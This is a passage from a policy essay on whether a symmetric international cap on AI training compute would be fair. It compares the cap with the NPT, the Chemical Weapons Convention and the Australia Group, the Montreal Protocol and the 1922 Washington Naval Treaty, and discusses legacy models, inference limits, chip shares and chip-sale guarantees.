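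The two previous failures weren't directly about disarmament either. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East. More disarmament might not have prevented any of the three failures, so they are weaker evidence against Article VI than they first appear. The deletions are better evidence because the five wanted them and they concern disarmament itself. Elbahtimy, who was in the room, also thinks the deletions left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the document passed.

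### What the nuclear-weapon states can say for themselves

The five nuclear-weapon states have a better defence than their critics often allow. The world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. At the 1995 conference, according to the Acronym Institute, each of the five cited its record as evidence that it had complied. Britain also welcomed the end of the nuclear arms race, which was reasonable at the time. But it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed to the cuts, since most of them followed the end of the Cold War and came from bilateral treaties or unilateral decisions.

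The trend has also worsened. Chatham House says China's nuclear build-up is accelerating, and France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

The five nuclear-weapon states can also point out that Article VI binds every member. The ICJ said the duty formally concerned all 182 states then in the treaty, and that any realistic search for disarmament needs the cooperation of all states. A government that suspects Iran of wanting a bomb has some reason to hesitate before giving up its own weapons. Harries adds that some of the states that pushed hardest for disarmament in the 1960s, including India, had nuclear ambitions themselves. A state with other motives can still have a justified complaint about discrimination, but its motives are worth checking.

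Because the duty is shared, though, each state can put off its own part until another state acts. At the 2026 conference the United States said that all five had responsibilities under Article VI and proposed talks that would include China. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Each position is defensible, but together they have led to no negotiations.

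### What a cap in force would change

A training cap would differ from Article VI in the ways that have caused the most trouble. It is much closer to New START, as the draft by Scher and colleagues shows.

| | Article VI | New START | Cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Negotiate on disarmament | Stay below a ceiling | Stay below a ceiling |
| Figure | None | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 missiles and bombers | 10²⁴ FLOP for a new training run |
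| When it applies | No date for disarmament | 2011 to 2026 | From the agreement's entry into force |
| Inspection of the duty | None | On-site inspections, until 2020 | Declared clusters, monitoring, inspectors on site |

The ICJ reads Article VI as a duty to achieve a result, and the cap is also such a duty, but with a number and a date. If India accused the United States of failing to negotiate in good faith, American officials could reply with a list of meetings. An accusation that the United States had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be true or false, and chip records could help to settle it.

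The cap would also solve the problem of who goes first, because American and Indian developers would stop at the same ceiling on the same day, although inspection would lag by a few months. This depends on the entry-into-force clause. The treaty Miotti and Wasil drafted might bind Brazil and India years before the United States or China ratified it. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify before the treaty takes effect would prevent that.

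Other causes of the NPT's trouble would remain. New START had a numerical limit, a deadline and inspections, and it still ended once one side thought a third country's build-up had made the limit a bad deal. The United States and China could see a compute cap the same way. A numerical cap would make a breach easier to identify, but Brazil would still have no means of punishing one.

The cap would also have to be lowered as training methods improve, unless the draft's restrictions on research slow that improvement enough. At the recent rate of improvement, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's largest runs in seven or eight years. The United States or China could veto a lower cap. The existing cap would still bind them, but keeping it meaningful would depend on negotiations with no guaranteed result, much as disarmament does under Article VI.

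### If the leaders' limits come last

An AI agreement could repeat the problem with Article VI if it binds other countries before the United States and China. Suppose other countries first declare their clusters and accept limits on training in exchange for access to chips, while the United States and China promise to negotiate a cap on themselves once inspection methods are good enough. Five years later, inspectors have free access to data centres in Brazil and Malaysia, but neither the United States nor China has accepted a cap. American officials say they can't yet verify what China is doing, and Chinese officials say the country with the most compute should go first.

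This could happen without either government acting in bad faith. The other countries would have less to bargain with, because they would already have given the leaders what they wanted. The leaders' systems would have become more valuable, so the leaders would lose more by stopping. And since no inspection method is perfect, they would always have a respectable reason to wait for a better one.

American chip controls already restrict what data-centre owners in Brazil and Malaysia can buy, while no international limit applies to American AI training. A treaty that kept those controls and postponed the cap on the leading states would impose duties in the same order as the NPT.

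Doing some things in stages makes sense because nobody has yet tested the inspection methods at scale. The gradual route that Scher and colleagues describe avoids the worst of the problem because the United States and China go first. Where other countries must act early, the agreement could set a date for the leaders' cap and make everyone else's duties lapse if the leaders miss it. This would go further than Sweden's attempt in 1968 to make a lack of disarmament a ground for leaving the NPT.

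The powerful states refused such conditions during the NPT negotiations and could refuse them again. Castañeda thought an imperfect treaty was better than none, and he may well have been right, because Mexico still got an assurance that its neighbours wouldn't build nuclear weapons. Brazil would have less reason to accept a similar bargain over AI. Its neighbours are nowhere near training a leading model, and if Scher and colleagues are right about where the danger is, a treaty that bound the United States and China last would do little to protect Brazil.

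## Whether equal duties have ended such complaints under other treaties

No AI treaty exists, so nobody can observe whether a shared cap would stop other states from complaining. But treaties in other fields bind powerful states as well as weak ones, and the closest to a symmetric cap is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in April 1997.

### The ban on chemical weapons

No member of the CWC may make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members that already had stockpiles had to declare and destroy them by fixed deadlines, monitored by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States set some limits of its own on inspections, but the ban itself gives no member a privileged status like that of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. It also requires more of powerful states than a compute cap would, since American and Chinese companies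 could keep the models they had trained before the cap.

Russia had the largest stockpile of chemical weapons. It was supposed to finish destroying them by 2007 but received several extensions (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*). In September 2017 the OPCW (2017) announced that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 metric tons. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when it destroyed a sarin-filled rocket at an army depot in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that this was the last weapon in any member's declared stockpile. A US Department of Defense official said it was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

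Both countries missed the final extended deadline of April 2012, but the deadline gave other members a specific failure to complain about. Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, issues joint statements with China at the CWC's annual conferences. In its 2022 statement, the group expressed "serious concern" about the missed CWC deadline and urged the one remaining possessor to destroy its weapons faster (Non-Aligned Movement, 2022).

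Inspectors can't watch the destruction of undeclared weapons they don't know about. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights.

Russia has also been accused of using chemical weapons. Britain blamed it for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and in May 2024 the US State Department determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* quotes Ukrainian figures that put the number of chemical attacks at 1,891 by that month. Russia denies using chemical weapons, and the Ukrainian count comes from one side in the war. Still, the verified destruction of 39,967 tons of Russian chemical weapons didn't settle whether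 Russia was keeping to the treaty.

### The dispute over the Australia Group

The CWC also contains a promise about trade. Many chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Developing countries wanted to be sure that a ban on weapons wouldn't become an excuse to deny them such chemicals, so Article XI requires members to carry out the treaty without hampering each other's economic or technological development.

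But some of the main suppliers already had their own controls. They had set up the Australia Group in 1985, after it emerged that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran and had acquired the means to make them mostly from Western companies. The members agree on a common list of chemicals and equipment, and each requires its exporters to get a licence to sell them abroad. Zanders and French (1999) point out in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the controls make no distinction in principle between countries inside and outside the CWC. The controls also cover chemicals not on the CWC's own lists.

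In August 1992, while states were finishing the CWC, the Australia Group promised to review its controls "with the aim of removing such measures" for states that fully complied with the treaty. A September 1993 editorial, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, welcomed the promise but predicted that even fully compliant states would see the Group as discriminatory unless it admitted more countries. None of its 25 members was from Africa, and only one each came from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

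The promise had no deadline. In June 2002 the Australia Group announced tougher controls, partly because of fears about terrorism, according to a press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The Group still exists, and 42 countries and the European Union attended its June 2026 meeting, according to the Australia Group (2026).

The complaints have also continued. Reza Najafi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, attacked "arbitrary export control exclusive clubs" at the CWC in November 2022 (Najafi 2022). In its *Statement on Article XI at the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023), Iran demanded an action plan to deal with export restrictions. Iran has an obvious interest in looser controls, but Zanders and French report that several Central African states, which nobody suspected of wanting chemical weapons, also had great reservations about the Group continuing once the treaty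 was in force.

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, which allows a rough test of how far equal disarmament answers the complaint of discrimination. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement and China complained about the missed deadline for destruction and about "discriminatory restrictions" on trade. In November 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement (2025) no longer complained about the deadline, but it repeated the paragraph about discriminatory restrictions word for word.

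Diplomats often copy paragraphs from one year to the next, so identical wording doesn't prove that anybody still felt as strongly. The paragraph also doesn't name the Australia Group, and its example is "unilateral coercive measures", which usually means sanctions. Still, the repeated wording suggests that destroying the weapons answered the complaint about weapons but not the one about trade.

### What each side argues from the treaty

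The critics rely on Article XI of the CWC, which forbids members to maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. It also requires members to bring their national rules into line with the treaty and bars them from using the treaty as grounds for measures it does not provide for or permit. Since the CWC already has its own trade rules, which mainly restrict countries outside it, the critics see no need for a second set that also restricts members.

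The Australia Group relies on Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids parties to transfer chemical weapons or help anyone acquire them. A government that let its companies sell the ingredients of a nerve agent without checking the buyer could break that article. The Group adds that its members refuse a sale only on a well-founded concern that the buyer would divert the goods to a weapons programme. It also cites Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to take measures against such diversion.

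Article XI forbids only trade restrictions that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Refusing to supply a weapons programme is plainly compatible with those obligations, so the wording helps the suppliers more than the critics admit. However, the treaty doesn't spell out how a state must avoid assisting others, and Zanders and French think this leaves ample room for both readings.

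A better legal argument for the suppliers wouldn't remove the grievance, which is partly about who applies the rule. Suppose a pesticide manufacturer in a CWC member state orders a listed chemical from Germany, and German officials refuse a licence because they suspect diversion. They may be right, but they are also the ones who decide whether the suspicion is well founded, even though the buyer's government has accepted the same ban and inspections as Germany.

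The suppliers have some reason not to rely on OPCW inspections alone. Chloropicrin is a common soil fumigant, and because Russia is a CWC member, the treaty's trade rules don't stop other members from selling it there. MP-IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025) reports that the Group called that year for strict controls on chloropicrin exports because of the chemical's alleged use in Ukraine. If the Group had disbanded in 1997, its members would have had to improvise a response.

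### What the chemical case implies for chips

The same dispute could easily arise under a symmetric cap. Suppose Malaysia and the United States both joined the agreement, declared their clusters and stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP. If an American official could still refuse a licence to export chips to Malaysia, Malaysia would have much the same complaint as the Non-Aligned Movement, and the fact that the cap also bound American developers would not answer it.

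The draft by Scher and colleagues would mostly remove this complaint about chips, but not about chip-making equipment. It bans equipment sales by default, even between members, so India could be a member in good standing and still be unable to buy the machines to build its own industry. There is a safety reason for the ban, but the Australia Group also had one for its controls.

The grievance could well be worse over chips. Chemical plants are spread around the world, so a buyer refused by one country can often find another seller. A data-centre owner who can't get Nvidia's chips, or chips made on ASML's machines, has far fewer alternatives.

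The Group's 1992 promise left the suppliers to decide when their controls were no longer needed, and more than thirty years later they still think the controls are needed. A compute treaty could avoid this by listing the national controls that end once inspectors have confirmed a member's declarations, and by letting a buyer who is refused appeal to an international body. The suppliers would lose some ability to act on secret intelligence, which is a significant drawback, and they might not agree. But without such terms, the chip controls would remain a separate complaint even under a common cap.

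The CWC's equal ban may also be a poor guide to whether powerful states would accept a cap. Zanders and French argue that rivals can bargain away a weapon separately from other weapons only when it has a similar role in their military plans. In the late 1940s the United States wanted nerve agents to make up for the loss of its nuclear monopoly. By the 1970s and 1980s their main purpose was to deter Soviet chemical attacks, so each side could give them up if the other did. The two countries reached a preliminary agreement in 1989, and President George H. W. Bush soon offered to destroy 80% of the American stockpile if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level.

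An American company, however, would want a leading AI system even if China had none, because it could sell access to it. The great powers kept their nuclear weapons and gave up chemical weapons only after these had lost most of their military value. But a cap would require the United States and China to limit their AI compute while AI is becoming more valuable. So the CWC is better evidence about what an equal ban would achieve than about how easily states would agree to one.

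### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, but it did not give them all the same duties.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay meeting the limits by ten years. Later revisions required rich countries to stop almost all production and use of CFCs by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

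The delay wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out at first. They objected that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and now expected poor ones to buy more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, financed by the rich countries, to cover the extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

The 1990 amendment also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether the money and technology arrived. Sweden had failed to get a similar condition into the NPT. The members also changed the voting rules. They first try to tighten the limits by consensus. If that fails, a vote needs two-thirds overall and majorities among both the developing countries and the rest, so neither group can impose a new limit on the other.

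Fairness was not the only reason for this success. The treaty restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that didn't join, which gave them an incentive to do so. Chemical companies also found substitutes more quickly than most people expected, and no army depended on CFCs. Still, China and India had said that a lack of money was an obstacle, and they joined soon after other countries offered funding, which is fairly good evidence that the money mattered.

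The Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries would suit an AI treaty better than the ten extra years it gave them to comply. Ten more years of CFCs from India's refrigerators slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one oversized training run in India could cause a catastrophe. A ten-year exemption would also give American developers a reason to move there. The United States and China could instead pay for other countries' inspections and subsidise their access to computing power for permitted uses.

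An AI treaty could also adopt the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, which gave countries with different limits a shared say over changes to those limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Brazil would have the same ceiling as the United States but no veto over changes to it. The Montreal Protocol's history suggests that a government will sometimes accept unequal duties if it thinks the terms are reasonable and has some control over them.

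### Whether disarmament makes other states more cooperative

The symmetric cap rests partly on the hope that other states will cooperate more if the leading states restrain themselves. Researchers have debated a similar idea, the linkage argument, about nuclear weapons. It holds that progress on disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states makes other states more willing to support non-proliferation.

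In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2012) concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament "will tend to enhance support for nonproliferation". He examined how security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology might or might not connect the two, but he did not test the link statistically.

*Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his summary for policymakers from International Security, distinguishes a direct link from an indirect one. India is an example of the direct link, since Indian elites often cite China's arsenal as a reason for India to build its own. The indirect link is more relevant to fairness. A state that doesn't want nuclear weapons may still resent the broken promise of disarmament, and so refuse to help enforce the rules against others.

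Knopf considers this resentment the strongest reason to expect a link. States without nuclear weapons keep being asked to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, while the five nuclear-weapon states haven't met their old ones. He cites research showing that people react strongly to unfair treatment, sometimes against their own interests. In the ultimatum game, the best-known experiment of this kind, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Many people reject a low offer even though accepting it would leave them better off. But governments aren't individuals, and they usually have more time to calm down before they respond.

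Knopf also argues, less convincingly, that because neither side's reasoning applies to every case, some degree of linkage probably exists. But even if the sceptics' reasons don't cover every case, it doesn't follow that disarmament has changed any government's behaviour.

Brazil may be such a case. Its 2008 defence strategy said it would not accept additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and it has not signed the Additional Protocol. However, Brazil also has enrichment technology that it wants to keep secret and a plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, so it might have refused the protocol anyway.

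There is little statistical evidence. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on nuclear posture, note that scholars had rarely examined how states' policies affect the spread of nuclear weapons. In a later article, published in 2016, Kroenig compared the size of the American arsenal over the decades with other countries' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and reported no relationship.

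This result counts against a simple version of the linkage argument, but it doesn't settle the question. Few countries have ever started a nuclear weapons programme, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. Knopf also argues that other states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to whether the five intend to keep them for good. He has a point, since the Soviet Union and the United States could destroy tens of thousands of surplus warheads without changing that intention. But a claim about intentions is harder to test, because anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying the disarmament wasn't sincere enough.

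Deep cuts to the American nuclear arsenal could even encourage proliferation. Some American allies do without nuclear weapons because the United States has promised to defend them, and they might reconsider if its arsenal shrank too far. Gartzke and Kroenig report that Bleek and Lorber found evidence that such guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. Knopf replies that, in his own research, allies judged the guarantees more by their relationship with the United States than by the size of its arsenal.

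### The case that fairness is a pretext

Sceptics think governments decide on grounds of security and bring up fairness when it helps them. The NPT is good evidence for this. In the 1960s people predicted that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. As Scheinman (2021) points out, North Korea has since acquired them and South Africa has given them up, so there are about as many nuclear-armed states as there were thirty years ago. Among the likely reasons, he lists cooperation between the major powers, American security guarantees and a widely shared norm. The treaty has largely worked even though most of its members consider it unfair.

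Egypt's refusal to join the CWC also fits the sceptics' account. Egypt could not complain that the treaty gave anyone special rights, but it would not give up the option of chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear weapons outside the NPT. A ban on one weapon can look unfair to a state whose rival has a different one, even if the ban binds both. China might see a compute cap the same way if it believed the United States would keep its lead in other military technology.

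India's record suggests that some complaints are really about being left out. India spent decades attacking supplier clubs for denying technology to developing countries, then joined several, including the Australia Group in 2018.

But the sceptics' account fits some countries better than others. Zanders and French compared the regions of the world in 1998, when 59 signatories had yet to ratify the CWC and 26 states hadn't signed it. In the most hostile parts of the Middle East, promises about trade made no difference to whether a state joined. Further from the conflict, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia joined and protected their trade in chemicals. Several Central African states faced no chemical threat, and for them the promises about trade were a main consideration. Zanders and French inferred these motives from where the countries were and what their diplomats said, which is suggestive but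 not conclusive evidence.

If the same pattern held for AI, a fair offer would do little to persuade China, which would want to know whether a cap left it safer against the United States. Fairness could matter more to Brazil or Nigeria, which have no prospect of winning an AI race. An agreement would depend for decades on governments like theirs to search for undeclared clusters and punish smugglers.

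## Why an equal limit can have unequal effects

A symmetric cap sets the same ceiling on everyone's next training run, but it leaves each country with what it already has, and the United States and China have far more than anyone else. A Brazilian minister could agree that 10²⁴ FLOP means the same in Brasília as in Washington and still reasonably complain that the treaty locks in an American lead. American officials could reasonably reply that the cap mostly stops American companies.

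### Models trained before the cap

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the 50 to 100 models above its ceiling stay in use, partly because nobody could recall the published ones. A government could order companies to switch off the models they keep on their own servers, but Scher and colleagues would leave those running too. They want people to keep the benefits of services such as ChatGPT, and they think the danger lies in the next models.

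On the day after the cap took effect, OpenAI could keep selling its largest models, while a new company in Lagos could not train a model much better than the original GPT-4. Better training methods would gradually narrow that gap, but the draft also restricts the research that produces them. The better that restriction works, the longer new companies will be unable to match the older models, so a measure meant for safety also protects the companies that already have them.

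The owners could also make their old models more useful. With approval, they could post-train them up to the lower ceiling. Writing better instructions for a model doesn't count as training, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better. Anyone can try these methods on a model they have downloaded, but Article XIII gives states no access to other models they did not train unless the owner grants it.

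### Why inference has no cap

Inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. With 2025 methods, training needs far faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables could confine a cluster to inference. Policing inference would mean looking at what people use the models for, which is more invasive.

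Scher and colleagues also judged, in August 2025, that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warn that once a model could do so, a treaty would have to control inference too. Their judgement is more than a year old, so the case for leaving inference uncontrolled may already have weakened.

An equal cap can have unequal effects because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model. Suppose one country has 10,000 H100s, another has a million, and both obey the same cap. With chips running at half their peak speed, the smaller country could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days. The larger country has enough capacity to do it in 34 minutes, although in practice nobody could divide the work that finely. Both could have the same model by the end of the week.

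Suppose each copy of the model needs eight H100s. The smaller country can run 1,250 copies at once and the larger one 125,000. The ratio is 100 to 1 however many chips a copy needs. If the copies search software for security flaws, the larger country can search a hundred times as much.

The larger country could also train more models, because the cap applies to each training run separately. If inspectors approved every run, it could complete about 15,600 runs at the cap in a year, compared with 156 for the smaller country.

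A hundred times as many copies probably wouldn't produce a hundred times as much of everything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, without measuring it, that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of AI research. On that assumption, a hundredfold advantage in compute would make research ten times as fast. For work that divides easily, such as answering customers' calls, output would rise closer to a hundredfold.

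### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent estimate of national shares, published on 27 October 2026. About 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The research group based these figures on customs records and domestic production data, and the Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

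That gives the United States about seven times as much as China. The other 191 members of the United Nations share the remaining 18%, an average of less than 0.1% each. The United States has more than 700 times that average, so the hundredfold gap in the example is too small for most countries.

These figures show where chips are, which isn't always where their users are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers abroad can rent many of the large machines over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. That would be 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, if the two estimates refer to about the same time. ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

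Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

Older figures, from May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters of world capacity and China at 15%. They came from a dataset that covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch's data as lower bounds. The older and newer figures are not comparable, so they don't show that China's share has fallen from 15% to 10%.

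Foreign customers can rent American chips, but only while the owners and the US government allow it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A hospital in Nairobi that rents from one of them can use the chips but does not control them.

China can't easily close the gap with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

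However, countries' shares of the world's AI chips can change quickly. By Stanford HAI's figures, world capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. Who gets next year's chips therefore matters more than who has the current ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could jointly limit production to the chips needed for replacement and modest expansion. Unless they also changed who received the new chips, this limit would preserve today's ratios, and latecomers would lose the chance to catch up through growth.

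### Know-how

Few people have trained a very large model. Scher and colleagues estimated how many researchers a treaty would have to watch by counting the names on announcements and technical reports from six developers, three American and three Chinese. OpenAI listed 470 people for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and Meta 559 for Llama 3. The Chinese developers each listed between 168 and 199.

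Under a cap, these people keep what they know, but it could become harder for others to learn it. The draft forbids states to share prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. Depending on which research officials prohibited, a rule against improving American models could also stop an American professor from explaining the latest methods to students in São Paulo.

While the cap lasts, knowing how to run 100,000 chips together on one model has no legal use. It would matter if a country broke the agreement, or when the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the world can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. If the halt lasted five years, American and Chinese companies would restart well ahead of everyone else, but after thirty years most of the experts would have retired.

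### What the leaders would lose

A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would affect Nigeria very little at first, because nobody there was about to exceed it. American companies would have to stop their most valuable work and could no longer train larger models in data centres on which they had probably spent enormous sums. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

They are right that the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead. But it would keep its old models and most of the world's chips, so "cedes" is too strong for the first few years. How quickly the rest of the lead disappeared would depend on how much others could learn from existing models.

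DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both took more compute to train than the cap allows, but anyone can download them. A Brazilian company could therefore run models it would not be allowed to train, and learn a good deal from them. Chinese developers have continued to release strong models for download, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 hasn't fully closed the gap with the latest American models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found it well behind them in cyber capabilities.

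Developers can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation by Chinese developers cancels roughly half of that lead. The estimate is rough and reported second-hand, but if it is approximately right, a large advantage in compute produces a fairly small lead in ability. A newcomer under the cap could try distillation too, provided inspectors approved the technique and the training data.

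It is less certain that developers would keep publishing their models. Once nobody could legally train a replacement, a powerful existing model would be worth more to its owner if kept secret. Models already online would remain available, but a company that had planned to release its latest one might decide not to.

Who the cap restricts also depends on its level. A cap just above today's largest runs would restrict only the leaders and let everyone else catch up. The much lower cap that Scher and colleagues prefer would be safer if they are right about the danger, but it would also stop an Indian company planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. That company could fairly object that the Americans were allowed to do this in 2023.

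### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy faced a similar problem with battleships. They agreed to limit their fleets and scrap dozens of large warships, which the treaty listed by name, as described in the notes from If Anyone Builds It.

The treaty held every country to the same limits on each new battleship, which could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. But it set unequal limits on the total tonnage of each fleet: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A compute cap resembles the limit on individual ships. It restricts the size of each new model but not how many chips a country may have to run it, so each country's share of total computing power depends on how many chips it can buy.

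Japan's government was divided over accepting a limit of 60% of the American tonnage. Japanese naval planners thought an attacker needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would fall just short of that if Japan had 70% of its tonnage, but would exceed it if Japan had 60%. Katō Kanji, a naval adviser to the delegation, therefore insisted on 70%. The chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he doubted that Japan could win a building race against American industry. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their fortifications at several bases in the western Pacific.

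Japan also refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans considered unfinished. It kept the ship, but the Americans then finished two more and Britain built two new ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty could easily have the same argument over a model that finished training a week before the deadline. Letting existing models stay in use also gives every leading developer a reason to complete its largest runs before then.

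Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi agreed to further limits in 1930 over the navy's objections, the dispute became a constitutional crisis, and an ultranationalist shot him that November. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Japan's ambitions in China were also a major reason for that decision. The treaty still limited battleship building for more than a decade, which suggests that a country can tolerate an unequal deal for some time if the alternative is a race it expects to lose.

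Before leaving, Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the main fleets. The United States and Britain, the leading naval powers, refused. They had to spread their ships over several oceans and thought equal totals would leave Japan stronger in the western Pacific.

### Retiring the old models

The most direct remedy would be to scrap models above the cap, as the naval powers scrapped ships. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires roughly this. It would please governments that own no such models, but developers would lose their main products, and the users of those products would have to switch to weaker ones.

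AI models are also harder to scrap than battleships. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive. Inspectors could confirm that monitored data centres no longer ran it, but they could not rule out that someone had kept a copy.

Open models would also remain available under a cap. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so the burden of the cap would probably fall most heavily on American companies that keep theirs private. The United States would not consider this fair, though China might.

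A more modest rule would exempt only models finished before negotiations became public. It would leave most of the inequality in place but remove the incentive for a last-minute rush.

### Limiting inference

A treaty could instead limit how much computing each country may use to run models. The draft already allows inspectors to restrict chip speed, although the purpose is to keep the chips from being used for training.

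Quotas would be hard to choose. If every country got the same quota, Luxembourg would have as much compute as India. Quotas by population would give the United States about 4% of the total and China about 17%, which no American government would accept. Quotas based on present shares would satisfy the United States and almost nobody else. Any compromise would raise the same kind of argument that Japan had over naval ratios in 1922.

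Strict quotas would also leave useful chips idle and require closer monitoring of ordinary users. They make the most sense if inference itself becomes dangerous, in which case countries would need to limit it whether or not anyone complained about fairness.

### Sharing access to models

Sharing the use of permitted models would be cheaper. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible incentive to join, and their gradual route includes pooled resources so that countries don't each need their own programme. Their draft articles don't make either a right. A stronger treaty could guarantee every member a certain amount of use at a low price, somewhat as the NPT promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

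American companies already sell access to their models, so guaranteeing access would cost them little unless the price was very low. The guarantee could satisfy a government that mainly wants better translation or medical advice. India might still object that access to American models would not give it the AI industry it wanted.

Access over the internet is also easy to withdraw. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban countries outside the agreement from using their models this way, and a government that had quarrelled with Washington might fear the same treatment even as a member. Keeping copies of the models in monitored data centres in several countries would make users' access more secure. But the owners would have to trust more people with their parameters, and a thief could carry a model out on a drive.

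China has its own leading developers and would gain less from shared access, so it would probably care more about chips.

### Guaranteeing chip sales

Under the draft, officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members. A guarantee would require them to approve a sale unless they could show that the buyer had broken the agreement. It would help Malaysia and Brazil, whose data-centre owners now face American licensing rules.

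Even current American policy on chip sales to China is unsettled. A January 2026 rule allows the US government to approve sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. The Institute for Progress has also argued that withholding powerful chips is the best way to maximise America's short-term advantage in computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as still undecided between deals with China and stricter enforcement.

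More chips for China would make the treaty fairer but could make it harder to enforce, because a country that secretly broke it could catch up faster. This gives the United States a reason to hesitate even if it no longer wanted to stay ahead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had paused, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

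The same risk hardly applies to Nigeria, but a right to buy chips is not much use without money. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a country that wanted 1% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would need about $5.3 billion for the chips, before paying for buildings and electricity. For most countries with a grievance, the guarantee would need to come with a fund like the one that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol.

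## Voluntary inspection of the nuclear-weapon states as a model

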